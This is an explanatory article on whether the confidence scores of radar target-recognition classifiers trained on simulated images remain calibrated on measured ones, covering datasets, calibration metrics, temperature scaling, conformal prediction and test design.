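# Can the confidence of a target classifier trained on simulated sensor images be trusted on real ones?

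## Simulated target images and what a confidence score means

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find vehicles, ships or aircraft in sensor images and name their type. Much of the work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes it gathers along a flight path into one detailed image. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into detection, which searches a large scene for small regions that may hold a target, and classification, which assigns each region a type, such as T-72 tank or ZIL-131 truck. The classifier is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. It reports each type with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should be the probability that the type is correct.

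Labelled images of military vehicles are hard to obtain, so many developers train classifiers on simulated images, which a computer calculates from a model of the vehicle, the scene and the sensor. The classifier is then used on measured images, which a real sensor records. Its accuracy may drop on these images, and developers know to check for that. Its confidence may also stop matching its accuracy, which is harder to notice because the confidence scores can stay the same when accuracy drops. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time can still output a confidence of 95%.

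A mismatch between confidence and accuracy matters when a confidence threshold decides which detections a person reviews. Suppose a system automatically reports every detection above 90% confidence and sends the rest to an image analyst. If confidence matches accuracy, at most about one in ten automatic reports is wrong. If the classifier's confidence is 95% but it is right only 70% of the time, three in ten are wrong and the analyst never sees them. An underconfident classifier fills the analyst's queue with cases it had right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example, in which a diagnosis passes to a doctor when confidence is low.

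Some target classifiers are already trained without measured images. *Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes an identifier that learns entirely from simulated signatures, and an Army demonstrator that identifies 34 types of military ground vehicle. The identifier produces match scores, and a user can set a threshold on them to decide which detections to declare as targets.

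### Radar images of vehicles

A radar image of a tank looks little like a tank. The radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so a surface looks bright only where it reflects energy back toward the antenna, such as a flat plate perpendicular to the beam or the corner where a turret meets a hull. Ground that the vehicle hides from the beam stays dark, and a grain called speckle, caused by how the radar combines echoes, covers the whole scene. But the sensor works at night and through cloud.

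The vehicle is also small in the image. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, common in this research, a vehicle seven metres long and three and a half wide spans about 23 by 12 resolution cells. Bray and Erteza say a vehicle usually covers a few hundred pixels. Those pixels change radically as the vehicle turns. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a small change in azimuth (the compass direction from which the radar views the vehicle) or elevation (how steeply the radar looks down) can alter which reflections dominate. A classifier therefore needs examples from all around each vehicle, at closely spaced angles.

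That requirement makes measured images expensive. A radar of this kind has to be flown, and *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* gives this as the main reason radar data are scarce. Somebody must also record which vehicle stood where and in what state, because few people can label such an image by eye. The number of images also multiplies with each condition that is varied. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated ten vehicles at three elevations and every half degree of azimuth. That came to 21,600 images with each vehicle in one configuration on one kind of ground. A second turret position would double the number, and so would an optional fuel tank.

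Measuring real radar images instead of simulating them is slow. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection of measured radar images of vehicles, took nearly two years to produce and contains 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes. For another country's newest vehicle, it may be impossible to obtain any measured images.

### Making a simulated radar image

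A simulation begins with a computer-aided design model, which describes the vehicle's surface as a mesh of small flat facets. Someone also has to choose the vehicle's pose, including which way the turret points and whether the hatches are open. The radar waves in the standard datasets are about 3 centimetres long, so details of that size affect the echo. SAMPLE's makers corrected old models and adjusted their doors and hatches by hand to match photographs. Camus and colleagues used one off-the-shelf model from the Internet for each vehicle type and left it unadjusted, because an operational user would seldom know the vehicle's exact state.

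The simulator then needs a reflectivity and a dielectric constant (a measure of how a substance responds to an electric field) for each facet's material. These values are assumptions, and Camus and colleagues used generic ones. No model in common use includes the dents and dirt of a particular tank.

The simulation should also include the ground, because radar waves bounce between the vehicle's sides and the soil before they return. *Civilian Vehicle Radar Data Domes* (2010), which describes simulated radar data for ordinary cars, includes a ground plane for this reason. A flat plane makes the bounces too strong and too regular, so Camus and colleagues built nine rough ones, with typical height variations from 0.4 to 8 centimetres. Changing only which of the nine they used changed the resulting classifiers' accuracy on measured images by about four percentage points.

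The next step is ray tracing. The program sends a dense bundle of rays at the scene from the radar's direction and follows each one from facet to facet using geometrical optics, in which a ray leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived. At the last facet, it uses physical optics to approximate the strength and phase of the wave that the facet sends back to the antenna. Solving the full equations of electromagnetism would be more accurate, but it takes far too long for thousands of images of a whole vehicle. With one ray per square centimetre, the simulator Salsa produced all 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card.

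A simulator can turn echoes into an image in two ways. The more thorough way is to repeat the ray tracing for every pulse along the simulated flight path, often hundreds or thousands of them, and then focus the echoes into an image as a real radar's processor would. The simulator in *Physics-Based GPU-Accelerated SAR Simulator for ATR Database Generation*, a NATO conference paper, divides this work between two modules, one for the echoes and another for the raw radar data and the focusing. The faster way, used in Salsa's fast mode, is to trace rays once, from the middle of the flight path, and place each returning echo on a grid. This produces a "source image" that has no noise and shows every reflection as a perfect point. The program then blurs it to the resolution of the chosen sensor and adds that sensor's side lobes (faint false echoes around bright points) and thermal noise. This method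 loses effects that depend on the antenna's movement, such as shadows that shift gradually during the pass.

Two simulators can produce different images of the same vehicle. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) gave identical 3D models and materials to Salsa and to MOCEM, an older French program that finds standard reflecting shapes in a model, such as plates and corners, and computes each one's reflection from a formula. MOCEM's image was closer to a measured image of a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle in some areas, and Salsa's was closer in others. Training sets made with different simulators can therefore contain different errors.

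Infrared and optical simulators start from the same kind of 3D model but need different physics. An infrared image records heat, so the simulator must model surface temperatures (a running engine, armour after a day in the sun), how strongly each material radiates, and how much the air absorbs on the way to the detector. An optical image records reflected light, so the simulator must model paint, texture, sun angle, shadow and haze. SAMPLE's makers suggest using the free rendering program Blender for optical images.

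### MSTAR and SAMPLE

Two public datasets dominate research on radar images of vehicles, and *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025) still names them as the focus of prior work. The older is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US military collected from the air in the 1990s. Liu and colleagues counted 14,557 measured images of ten vehicle types in it and found that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The standard experiment trains a classifier on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees elevation and tests it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees, with views from nearly every degree of azimuth.

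Classifiers now reach about 99% on that experiment, but this figure should be read with caution. The training and test images differ by only two degrees of elevation, and most of the public images come from a single location, so the background can help classifiers identify the target. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* cites methods that classified MSTAR images well even with the targets hidden. MSTAR also contains only measured images, so it can't be used on its own to study the move from simulated to real images. Researchers can, however, train on their own simulated images and test on MSTAR's measured ones, as the makers of Salsa did.

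SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) fills that gap by pairing each measured image with a simulated one of the same vehicle type, from the same angle and with the same sensor settings. "Synthetic" is the field's usual word for simulated. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the dataset in 2019, and many of its measured images come from MSTAR. The ten vehicle types are five Soviet designs that MSTAR also contains (2S1, BMP2, BTR70, T72 and ZSU23-4) and five American ones (M1, M2, M35, M60 and M548). Camus and colleagues give the usual division as 806 pairs for training, at elevations of 14 to 16 degrees, and 539 pairs for testing, at 17 degrees. In the hardest version, a researcher trains on the simulated images from the training pairs and tests on the measured images from the test pairs.

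SAMPLE's azimuths run only from 10 to 80 degrees, less than a fifth of the circle, and leave out the views from straight ahead, behind and the side, which may be harder. It has only one example of each vehicle type, so it cannot be used to test how a classifier handles a different T-72 with different equipment. Its simulated vehicles also match the measured ones more closely than an operational user could expect. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes, however, that the simulated ground is a uniform rough surface, which leaves visible differences from the measured images in the speckle and in how brightly the ground reflects.

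### Confidence and calibration

For each image a neural network first computes one raw score per class, written $z_1, z_2$ and so on. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network picks the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose a network with three vehicle classes gives raw scores of 5 to the T-72, 3 to the T-62 and 1 to the ZIL-131. Softmax turns these into 87%, 12% and 2% (with rounding), so the network picks the T-72 with 87% confidence. Although softmax always produces numbers that look like probabilities, it cannot guarantee that the network is right 87% of the time when its confidence is 87%.

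Calibration is the name for that further property. A classifier is calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No finite test can check calibration exactly, because hardly any two predictions have the same confidence. The usual approach is to group predictions by confidence, such as everything from 80% to 90%, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

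Expected calibration error (ECE) squeezes the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a group,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

In a test of 100 images, a classifier might average 95% confidence on 60 of them and get 48 right (80%), a gap of 15 percentage points. On the other 40, it might average 65% confidence and get 26 right (65%), so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the images, which gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

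A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One that guesses at random among ten equally common vehicles and always reports 10% confidence has an ECE of zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE also doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Sampling noise is another problem. Splitting SAMPLE's 539 test images into the 15 groups that Guo and colleagues use leaves an average of 36 per group. An accuracy of 80% measured on 36 images has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so small differences in ECE on a test of that size mean little.

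Calibration also depends on the stream of images, so a classifier that is calibrated on one stream may not be calibrated on another. Bray and Erteza report an operational case in which Sandia's older identifier could not calculate confidence correctly unless its users knew the ratio of real targets to "confusers", which are non-target vehicles that resemble targets.

### Temperature scaling and its relatives

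Modern networks tend to be overconfident even on images of the kind they trained on. Guo and colleagues found ECEs of 4 to 10 points on most of the photograph and text collections they tried. They attribute the overconfidence to training, which minimises the log loss, the sum over examples of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower that loss further only by raising its confidence, which then exceeds its accuracy on new images.

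Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the scores of 5, 3 and 1 in the example become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the answer is still "T-72" and accuracy stays the same. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence, while a $T$ above 1 lowers it and moves the probabilities closer to an even split among the classes as $T$ grows. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that fitted values are usually above 1, as one would expect if classifiers are overconfident.

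To fit $T$, the developer sets aside labelled images that the network did not train on, the calibration set, and leaves the network itself alone. The fitted $T$ is the value that makes the log loss on those images smallest:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(T)$ is the scaled probability of image $i$'s true class. Log loss is suitable because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 0.69 when the true class gets a probability of 50% and 4.6 when it gets 1%, so a few confident errors in the calibration set raise $T$, while many low-confidence correct answers lower it. The search takes a fraction of a second. Scaling with the fitted $T$ cut one network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points on a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

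For that result, Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test images all come from the same distribution, meaning the same source in the same mix. $T$ is an estimate of how overconfident a network is on the calibration images, and it applies to other images only to the extent that the network is equally overconfident on them.

Two older corrections appear in the same literature. Platt scaling, in its two-class form, passes the raw score $z$ through an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted on the calibration set. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps reported confidence to corrected confidence.

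### Prediction sets

Instead of "T-72, 87%", a system can också report a list, such as "T-72 or T-62". The developer builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the true type at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that listing every class each time gives full coverage, so a good method keeps the sets short and allows longer ones for harder images.

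Split conformal prediction is the standard recipe, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in a few steps. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, say 0.1. For each of the $n$ images in the calibration set, compute $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}$, which is large when the network gave the true class little probability. Sort these values and take as the cut-off $\hat{q}$ the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image $x$, the prediction set is

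$$C(x) = \{\,k : p_k(x) \ge 1 - \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 500 calibration images, the cut-off is the 451st value. If that value is 0.9, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 10%, so the image in the earlier example gets "T-72 or T-62". With fewer than nine calibration images, the cut-off position falls beyond the end of the list, and the only safe set is one containing every class.

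Coverage is guaranteed to be at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no values are tied, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. With 500 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is between 90% and 90.2%. The guarantee holds for any network, however bad its probabilities, but a poor network produces larger sets. The lower bound comes from ranking the new image's value (for its true class) among the 500 calibration values. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the calibration images, its value is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions, so it has a 451 in 501 chance of being among the lowest 451, just over 90%.

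The coverage guarantee depends on that condition, which statisticians call exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) formally defines it to mean that reordering the images in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Images drawn independently from a single source satisfy it. A calibration set of simulated images followed by a test image from a real radar generally does not. *Robust Validation* (2020) warns that the guarantee fails even if only the distribution of the images changes and the relation between image and label stays the same.

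Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all images. Coverage could be 90% overall but 98% on trucks and 70% on one type of tank.

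## Why calibration on simulated images need not hold on measured ones

In *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define calibration as a joint property of a classifier and a distribution of images. An ECE of 1 point on held-out simulated images therefore shows that the classifier is well calibrated on simulated images, but not that it is well calibrated on measured ones.

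### The condition for transfer

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on simulated images. It is also calibrated on measured images exactly when

$$P_{\text{measured}}(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = P_{\text{simulated}}(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p)$$

for every confidence $p$ that it reports on measured images. In words, its predictions at 80% confidence must be right as often on measured images as on simulated ones, and likewise at every other level.

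A classifier can be less accurate on measured images than on simulated ones and still be calibrated. For example, on both simulated and measured images, a classifier might be right on 99% of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence and on 79% of those it makes with 79% confidence. If it has 99% confidence on nine in ten simulated images and 79% on the rest, its accuracy on them is 97%. If it has 99% confidence on only half of the measured images, its accuracy drops to 89%, but it is still calibrated because its confidence fell by the right amount on the harder images.

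A drop in accuracy is a useful warning of miscalibration, because a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy (Luo and colleagues call this weaker property consistency). ECE can never be smaller than the difference between the two. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) reports almost 95% accuracy on measured images from SAMPLE after training on simulated ones. Camus and colleagues report that this figure fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable scenario. For a classifier to stay calibrated through such a drop, its average confidence would also have to fall by about 29 points.

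### Why covariate shift is not enough

Covariate shift changes how often different images occur but not the relation between image and label. If an aircraft flies a new route and records more vehicles head-on, the mix of images changes, but any given image is as likely to show a T-72 as before. It seems that calibration should survive such a shift.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out when it does. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's answer is right for image $x$. Covariate shift doesn't alter $r(x)$. But accuracy at confidence $p$ is an average of $r(x)$ over all the images that receive that confidence:

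$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x) \mid \hat{p}(x) = p\,]$$

The shift from simulated to measured images can change which images are in the group, and therefore its average. Dong and colleagues prove that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same if and only if the simulated and measured averages are equal.

A classifier that is calibrated on simulated images can be overconfident on measured ones just because the mix of views differs, even if its accuracy on each view stays the same. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on both side views, which it always gets right, and head-on views, which it gets right 80% of the time. If the simulated images contain equal numbers of each, its accuracy at that confidence level is 90%, so it looks calibrated. If only one in ten of the measured images at that level is a side view, its accuracy there is 82%.

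Dong and colleagues also give a case where the shift leaves calibration error unchanged. Their input is a single number $x$, which follows a bell curve centred on −0.5 before the shift and on +0.5 after it. The classifier gives class one a score of $1 - x^2/4$, while the true probability is $1 - |x|/2$. The inputs −1 and +1 both get a score of 75%, and both have a true probability of 50%. After the shift, +1 is more common than −1, but the calibration error stays the same because the classifier is equally wrong about both. Covariate shift can therefore be harmless to calibration, but here that depends on a symmetry between positive and negative inputs, and we should not expect a similar symmetry in images of tanks.

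A classifier whose confidence equalled $r(x)$ on every image would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. Calibration on simulated images is a much weaker condition, since it only requires the differences between confidence and $r(x)$ to average to zero across the simulated images at each confidence level.

The move from simulated to measured images may not be a pure covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same. If T-72s are a tenth of the simulated images and most of the measured ones, an ambiguous image is more likely to show a T-72 than it was in training. An error in a 3D model can have a similar effect, by tying a pattern of reflections to the wrong vehicle. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) adds artificial cloud, noise and blur to satellite and aerial images, and calls these changes covariate shift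 only to the extent that the label can still be recovered from the image. Importance weighting, a correction that gives more weight to simulated images resembling measured ones, assumes a pure covariate shift.

### An invented example with 1,000 images

The figures below are invented. They describe one classifier on 1,000 simulated images and on 1,000 measured images.

| Images | Confidence | Number | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
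|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 99% | 900 | 891 | 99% | 0 |
| Simulated | 79% | 100 | 79 | 79% | 0 |
| Measured | 98% | 750 | 525 | 70% | 28 |
| Measured | 74% | 250 | 75 | 30% | 44 |

On the simulated images, accuracy and average confidence are both 97%, and ECE is 0. On the measured images, accuracy is 60% and average confidence is 92%. ECE is 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 44 = 32 percentage points, or 0.32.

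Suppose the system reports every identification above 90% confidence without review. On simulated images it reports 900, of which 9 are wrong. On measured images it reports 750, of which 225 are wrong. The error rate among unreviewed reports rises from 1% to 30%.

When the classifier moves from simulated to measured images, its average confidence falls by only 5 points while its accuracy falls by 37. The analyst's queue grows from 100 images to 250, but that could be mistaken for a day of harder images. Someone who watched only the confidence scores would notice little, so detecting the problem requires labels for measured images.

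Confidence still ranks the images usefully in this example, because the predictions at 98% are right more often than those at 74%. But a given score no longer corresponds to the same accuracy as it did on simulated images. A real classifier can lose the useful ranking too.

### What differs between the images

One obvious difference between simulated and measured radar images is the ground. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, simulated ground lacks the slopes, rocks, plants and varied soils of real ground. Without echoes from these features, known as clutter, an image tends to have lower average brightness and lower variance. *Soft Segmented Randomization* treats differences in these two quantities as a main cause of the gap between simulated and measured images. The irregular outline of a vehicle and its shadow is hard to cut out, so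 a vehicle classifier usually receives the ground along with the target and is exposed to these differences.

Cutting the vehicle out of the image wouldn't remove the ground's influence, because waves that bounce between hull and soil change the vehicle's own signature. Camus and colleagues simulated 30 ground surfaces for every view and trained a classifier on all 648,000 images. It was 87% accurate on MSTAR's measured images, compared with 86% after training on their original 21,600 images, so most of the remaining errors presumably have other causes.

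One possible reason is that the simulated vehicle differs from the real one. The 3D model is an idealised vehicle, often with the wrong equipment, and the simulator only approximates how waves scatter from it. When Camus and colleagues compared two simulators, they limited Salsa to five bounces per wave and MOCEM to three, so echoes with more bounces are missing from the images. They found it hard to tell simulated images from measured ones by eye when the labels were hidden, but the vehicle signatures differed noticeably on closer comparison.

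A neural network picks up such differences. The team behind the SAMPLE dataset trained one on measured images, then removed its last layer so that it turned each image into a list of numbers. They plotted these lists in two dimensions, with similar lists close together. Most images of a given vehicle fell in the same region, whether simulated or measured, but within that region the two kinds formed neighbouring, partly separate groups. This happened even though the team had matched the simulated vehicles' hatches and doors to photographs.

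A vehicle's infrared image depends on what the vehicle has been doing. A tank that has just driven has a hot engine deck, exhaust and running gear. After a night parked, it may be close to the temperature of the grass, and around dawn and dusk the contrast between vehicle and background can vanish or reverse. A simulator has to assume some thermal state, and if it always assumes a running engine, the network may learn a hot spot that a parked tank doesn't have. The atmosphere is another source of error, because humid air absorbs part of the vehicle's radiation and emits its own, which weakens contrast with distance.

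Optical simulators are least accurate at reproducing lighting and texture. Rendered paint is usually too clean and uniform, and rendered shadows follow whatever sun and sky the developer chose. Real vehicles have mud, worn paint and camouflage nets, and real images have haze, noise and motion blur.

### How a network stays confident while wrong

Training rewards a network for using any feature that separates the classes in the training images. Suppose every simulated BMP-2 comes from one 3D model, and that model has a bright reflection behind the turret that no other model has. The reflection then identifies a BMP-2 perfectly in training, so no training image penalizes the network for relying on it too heavily, and the log loss keeps falling as the weight on it grows.

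Suppose, with invented numbers, that this reflection adds 4 to the raw score for BMP-2. A measured image shows a T-72, and its overall shape gives T-72 a score of 3 and BMP-2 a score of 2. With only these two classes, softmax gives 73% to T-72, which is correct. But a toolbox on this particular tank reflects in the same place, so the score for BMP-2 rises to 6 and softmax now gives 95% to BMP-2. The false cue has made the network's answer wrong and raised its confidence from 73% to 95%.

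Softmax confidence also depends only on the differences between class scores. If a measured image lacks the detail that normally supports all the classes, and every score drops by the same amount, the confidence doesn't change. A standard network has no separate output to indicate that an image is unlike its training data.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives a similar account for ordinary images. Its example is a network that misclassifies vehicles because it relies on image noise instead of shape. The paper observes that shifts mostly alter fine detail, so its method filters out fine detail during training. This has a greater drawback in radar, where the few bright points that distinguish one tank from another are also fine detail.

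Lehmann and colleagues looked for the mechanism in 15 pretrained networks, each of which turns an image into a list of features for a simple classifier. They compared the features of clean and corrupted images using an index that equals 1 when corruption leaves the arrangement of the images in feature space unchanged. The index averaged about 0.82 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and about 0.61 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Both groups lost accuracy, but confidence responded less to the corruption in the satellite and aerial group. In that group, about 14% of test images had features that moved more than the median and were still misclassified with over 90% confidence, against 6% in the other group. One possible explanation is that the classifier kept receiving features typical of clean images, so its confidence fell little. The evidence is only a correlation,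 and one network, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though the arrangement of its features also changed little.

### Why confidence can also be too low

A shift can also push confidence below accuracy. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the network picked the T-72 with 87% confidence. If a measured image has weaker contrast and every score is half as large, the network still picks the T-72, but with 67% confidence, as it would at a temperature of 2. If the network is still right on 87% of such images, it is underconfident by 20 points.

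Training methods for simulated images can add to this problem. Camus and colleagues randomise the resolution, ground clutter, noise and vehicle position of each training image, and add small perturbations chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible. Measured images may well be easier to classify than these. Camus and colleagues also average the outputs of five networks over 20 shifted copies of each test image, which lowers the top probability whenever the outputs disagree. A temperature that suits distorted simulated images could then be too high for ordinary measured ones.

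How a shift in the images affects calibration can also depend on whether the classifier was underconfident to begin with. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on photographs of the kind they trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4 points. On a new set of similar photographs, the newer networks were less accurate, but their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points because the shift raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which cancelled part of their original underconfidence. The older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points on the same photographs.

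For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises confidence, but after a shift the confidence may need to be lowered instead. On the two heaviest levels of image corruption, temperature scaling increased the ECE of another newer network, EVA, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident on simulated images is therefore a poor guide to which it will be on measured ones, and radar experiments have found both overconfidence and underconfidence.

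### What experiments on shifted images have found

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the standard reference, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on copies of the test images distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They also ran tests on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the test data shifted further from the training data, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

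Temperature scaling cut the median ECE across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 from 12.7 to 4.9 points, but a quarter of the versions still had an ECE of 18 points or more. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, lowered that upper quartile to 11 points. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE slightly, from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

Hekler and colleagues saw an improvement in calibration under shift, but it disappeared when they retrained their networks on medical images. On distorted photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose with classification error in every architecture, including ConvNeXt. They suggest that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. Radar images of military vehicles are not available in such numbers, so a target classifier probably behaves more like the medical networks.

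Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them under real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner, instead of artificial distortions. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on the original kind of image, so a developer who tests only on simulated images would see the worse calibration and miss the improvement under shift.

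Lehmann and colleagues' work comes closest to optical target recognition, although their training images were real and their shifts artificial. Under moderately heavy cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. They fitted a temperature for each network on 400 clean images. For the networks pretrained on overhead images, average ECE under that cloud was 40.3 points with this correction and 40.0 without it. Setting aside the least confident tenth of the images normally raises accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank as the corruption grew and eventually disappeared.

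They also ranked all 16 networks (15 pretrained and one with random, untrained features) by ECE on clean images and again under the same cloud. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If going from simulated to measured radar images has a similar effect, a developer who picks the classifier that is best calibrated on simulated images will do little better than picking one at random.

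## Building a test that shows the gap

Calibration on simulated images is a poor guide to calibration on measured ones, so judging a classifier requires some labelled measured images. A classifier's results on images used to train or adjust it don't show how it will do on new ones, so the test images should be kept separate, even though labelled measured images are scarce.

### Dividing the images

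A sound test uses five sets of images with no overlap.

| Set | Use |
|---|---|
| Simulated training | Train the network |
| Simulated calibration | Fit a temperature without any measured images |
| Simulated test | Measure accuracy and ECE on simulated images |
| Measured calibration | Fit a second temperature, for comparison |
| Measured test | Measure accuracy and ECE on measured images, once, at the end |

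The tester sets aside the measured test images and makes every choice without them, including the network's design, the length of training and the type of correction. The tester then records accuracy, average confidence and ECE on both test sets, first with the network's uncorrected confidence and then with each temperature. Suppose ECE on the measured test images is 20 points with the temperature fitted on simulated images and 5 with the one fitted on measured images. Then 15 of the 20 points come from the lack of measured labels, and the remaining 5 are sampling noise or errors that no single temperature can remove.

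Results on simulated images belong in the report alongside those on measured images, because a network may be overconfident on both. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) leaves out simulated test images because they resemble the training images. That is reasonable for a study of how well classifiers reject unfamiliar vehicles, but a high expected calibration error (ECE) on measured images doesn't by itself show that the move from simulation caused it.

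For calibration, it is better to hold out whole conditions from the simulated images, such as one elevation or turret position, or a second 3D model of each vehicle if there is one. Splitting the images at random is a mistake because, with a view every half degree, nearly every calibration image would have a close neighbour in the training set. The network would classify almost all the calibration images correctly, and the fitted temperature would be too low.

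### Why SAMPLE is a favourable test

SAMPLE's makers wanted the simulated and measured images to differ as little as possible, so that researchers could study the remaining difference. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, they based each 3D model on the specific vehicle the radar had imaged, identified by serial number. They checked details as small as 3 centimetres against photographs and written records from the radar data collection. A classifier trained on the simulated images has therefore learned from close copies of the same vehicles it is tested on.

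Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out another advantage. SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image so that the vehicle sits exactly where it does in the paired simulated image. Nobody could do that in the field, because finding the right pair requires knowing which vehicle the image shows.

SAMPLE is still useful because a classifier that is badly calibrated on it will probably be at least as badly calibrated in the field. However, good calibration on SAMPLE may not carry over to the field.

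### Accuracy with a looser match

Camus and colleagues changed SAMPLE's measured test images to see how much these advantages matter. They returned the vehicles to their original positions and added MSTAR images of other T-72s and BMP-2s, whose equipment differs from that of the 3D models. They then tried ten training methods that Inkawhich and colleagues had used on the original SAMPLE.

The best accuracy was 66%, compared with 89.5% for the same method on the original SAMPLE. (The figure of almost 95% quoted earlier came from averaging several networks.) The method combined added noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, with adversarial training, which alters the training images to increase the network's error. Much of the drop was due to position. To reach 66%, the training images also had to be shifted at random by up to five pixels, and without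 those shifts the method scored 47%.

The best method on the original SAMPLE was also different. It combined noise and dropout with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability slightly below 1, and it scored 91%. On the modified version it scored no more than 55%. Even the modified version was easier than a realistic test would be, since the 3D models still matched the measured vehicles for three quarters of the simulated training images.

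The same study then replaced SAMPLE's simulated images with new ones generated by MOCEM from 3D models found on the Internet. These models had many errors. For example, the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch, and a log on the back of the ZSU23-4 had the electrical properties of metal. On MSTAR's measured images, which show the vehicles from all sides, the method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20%, or 31% with random shifts. Training had converged normally in every case, so a developer watching only the simulated results would have had no warning. Camus and colleagues raised accuracy to 75% with their own method, which combines adversarial training with the randomised images described earlier.

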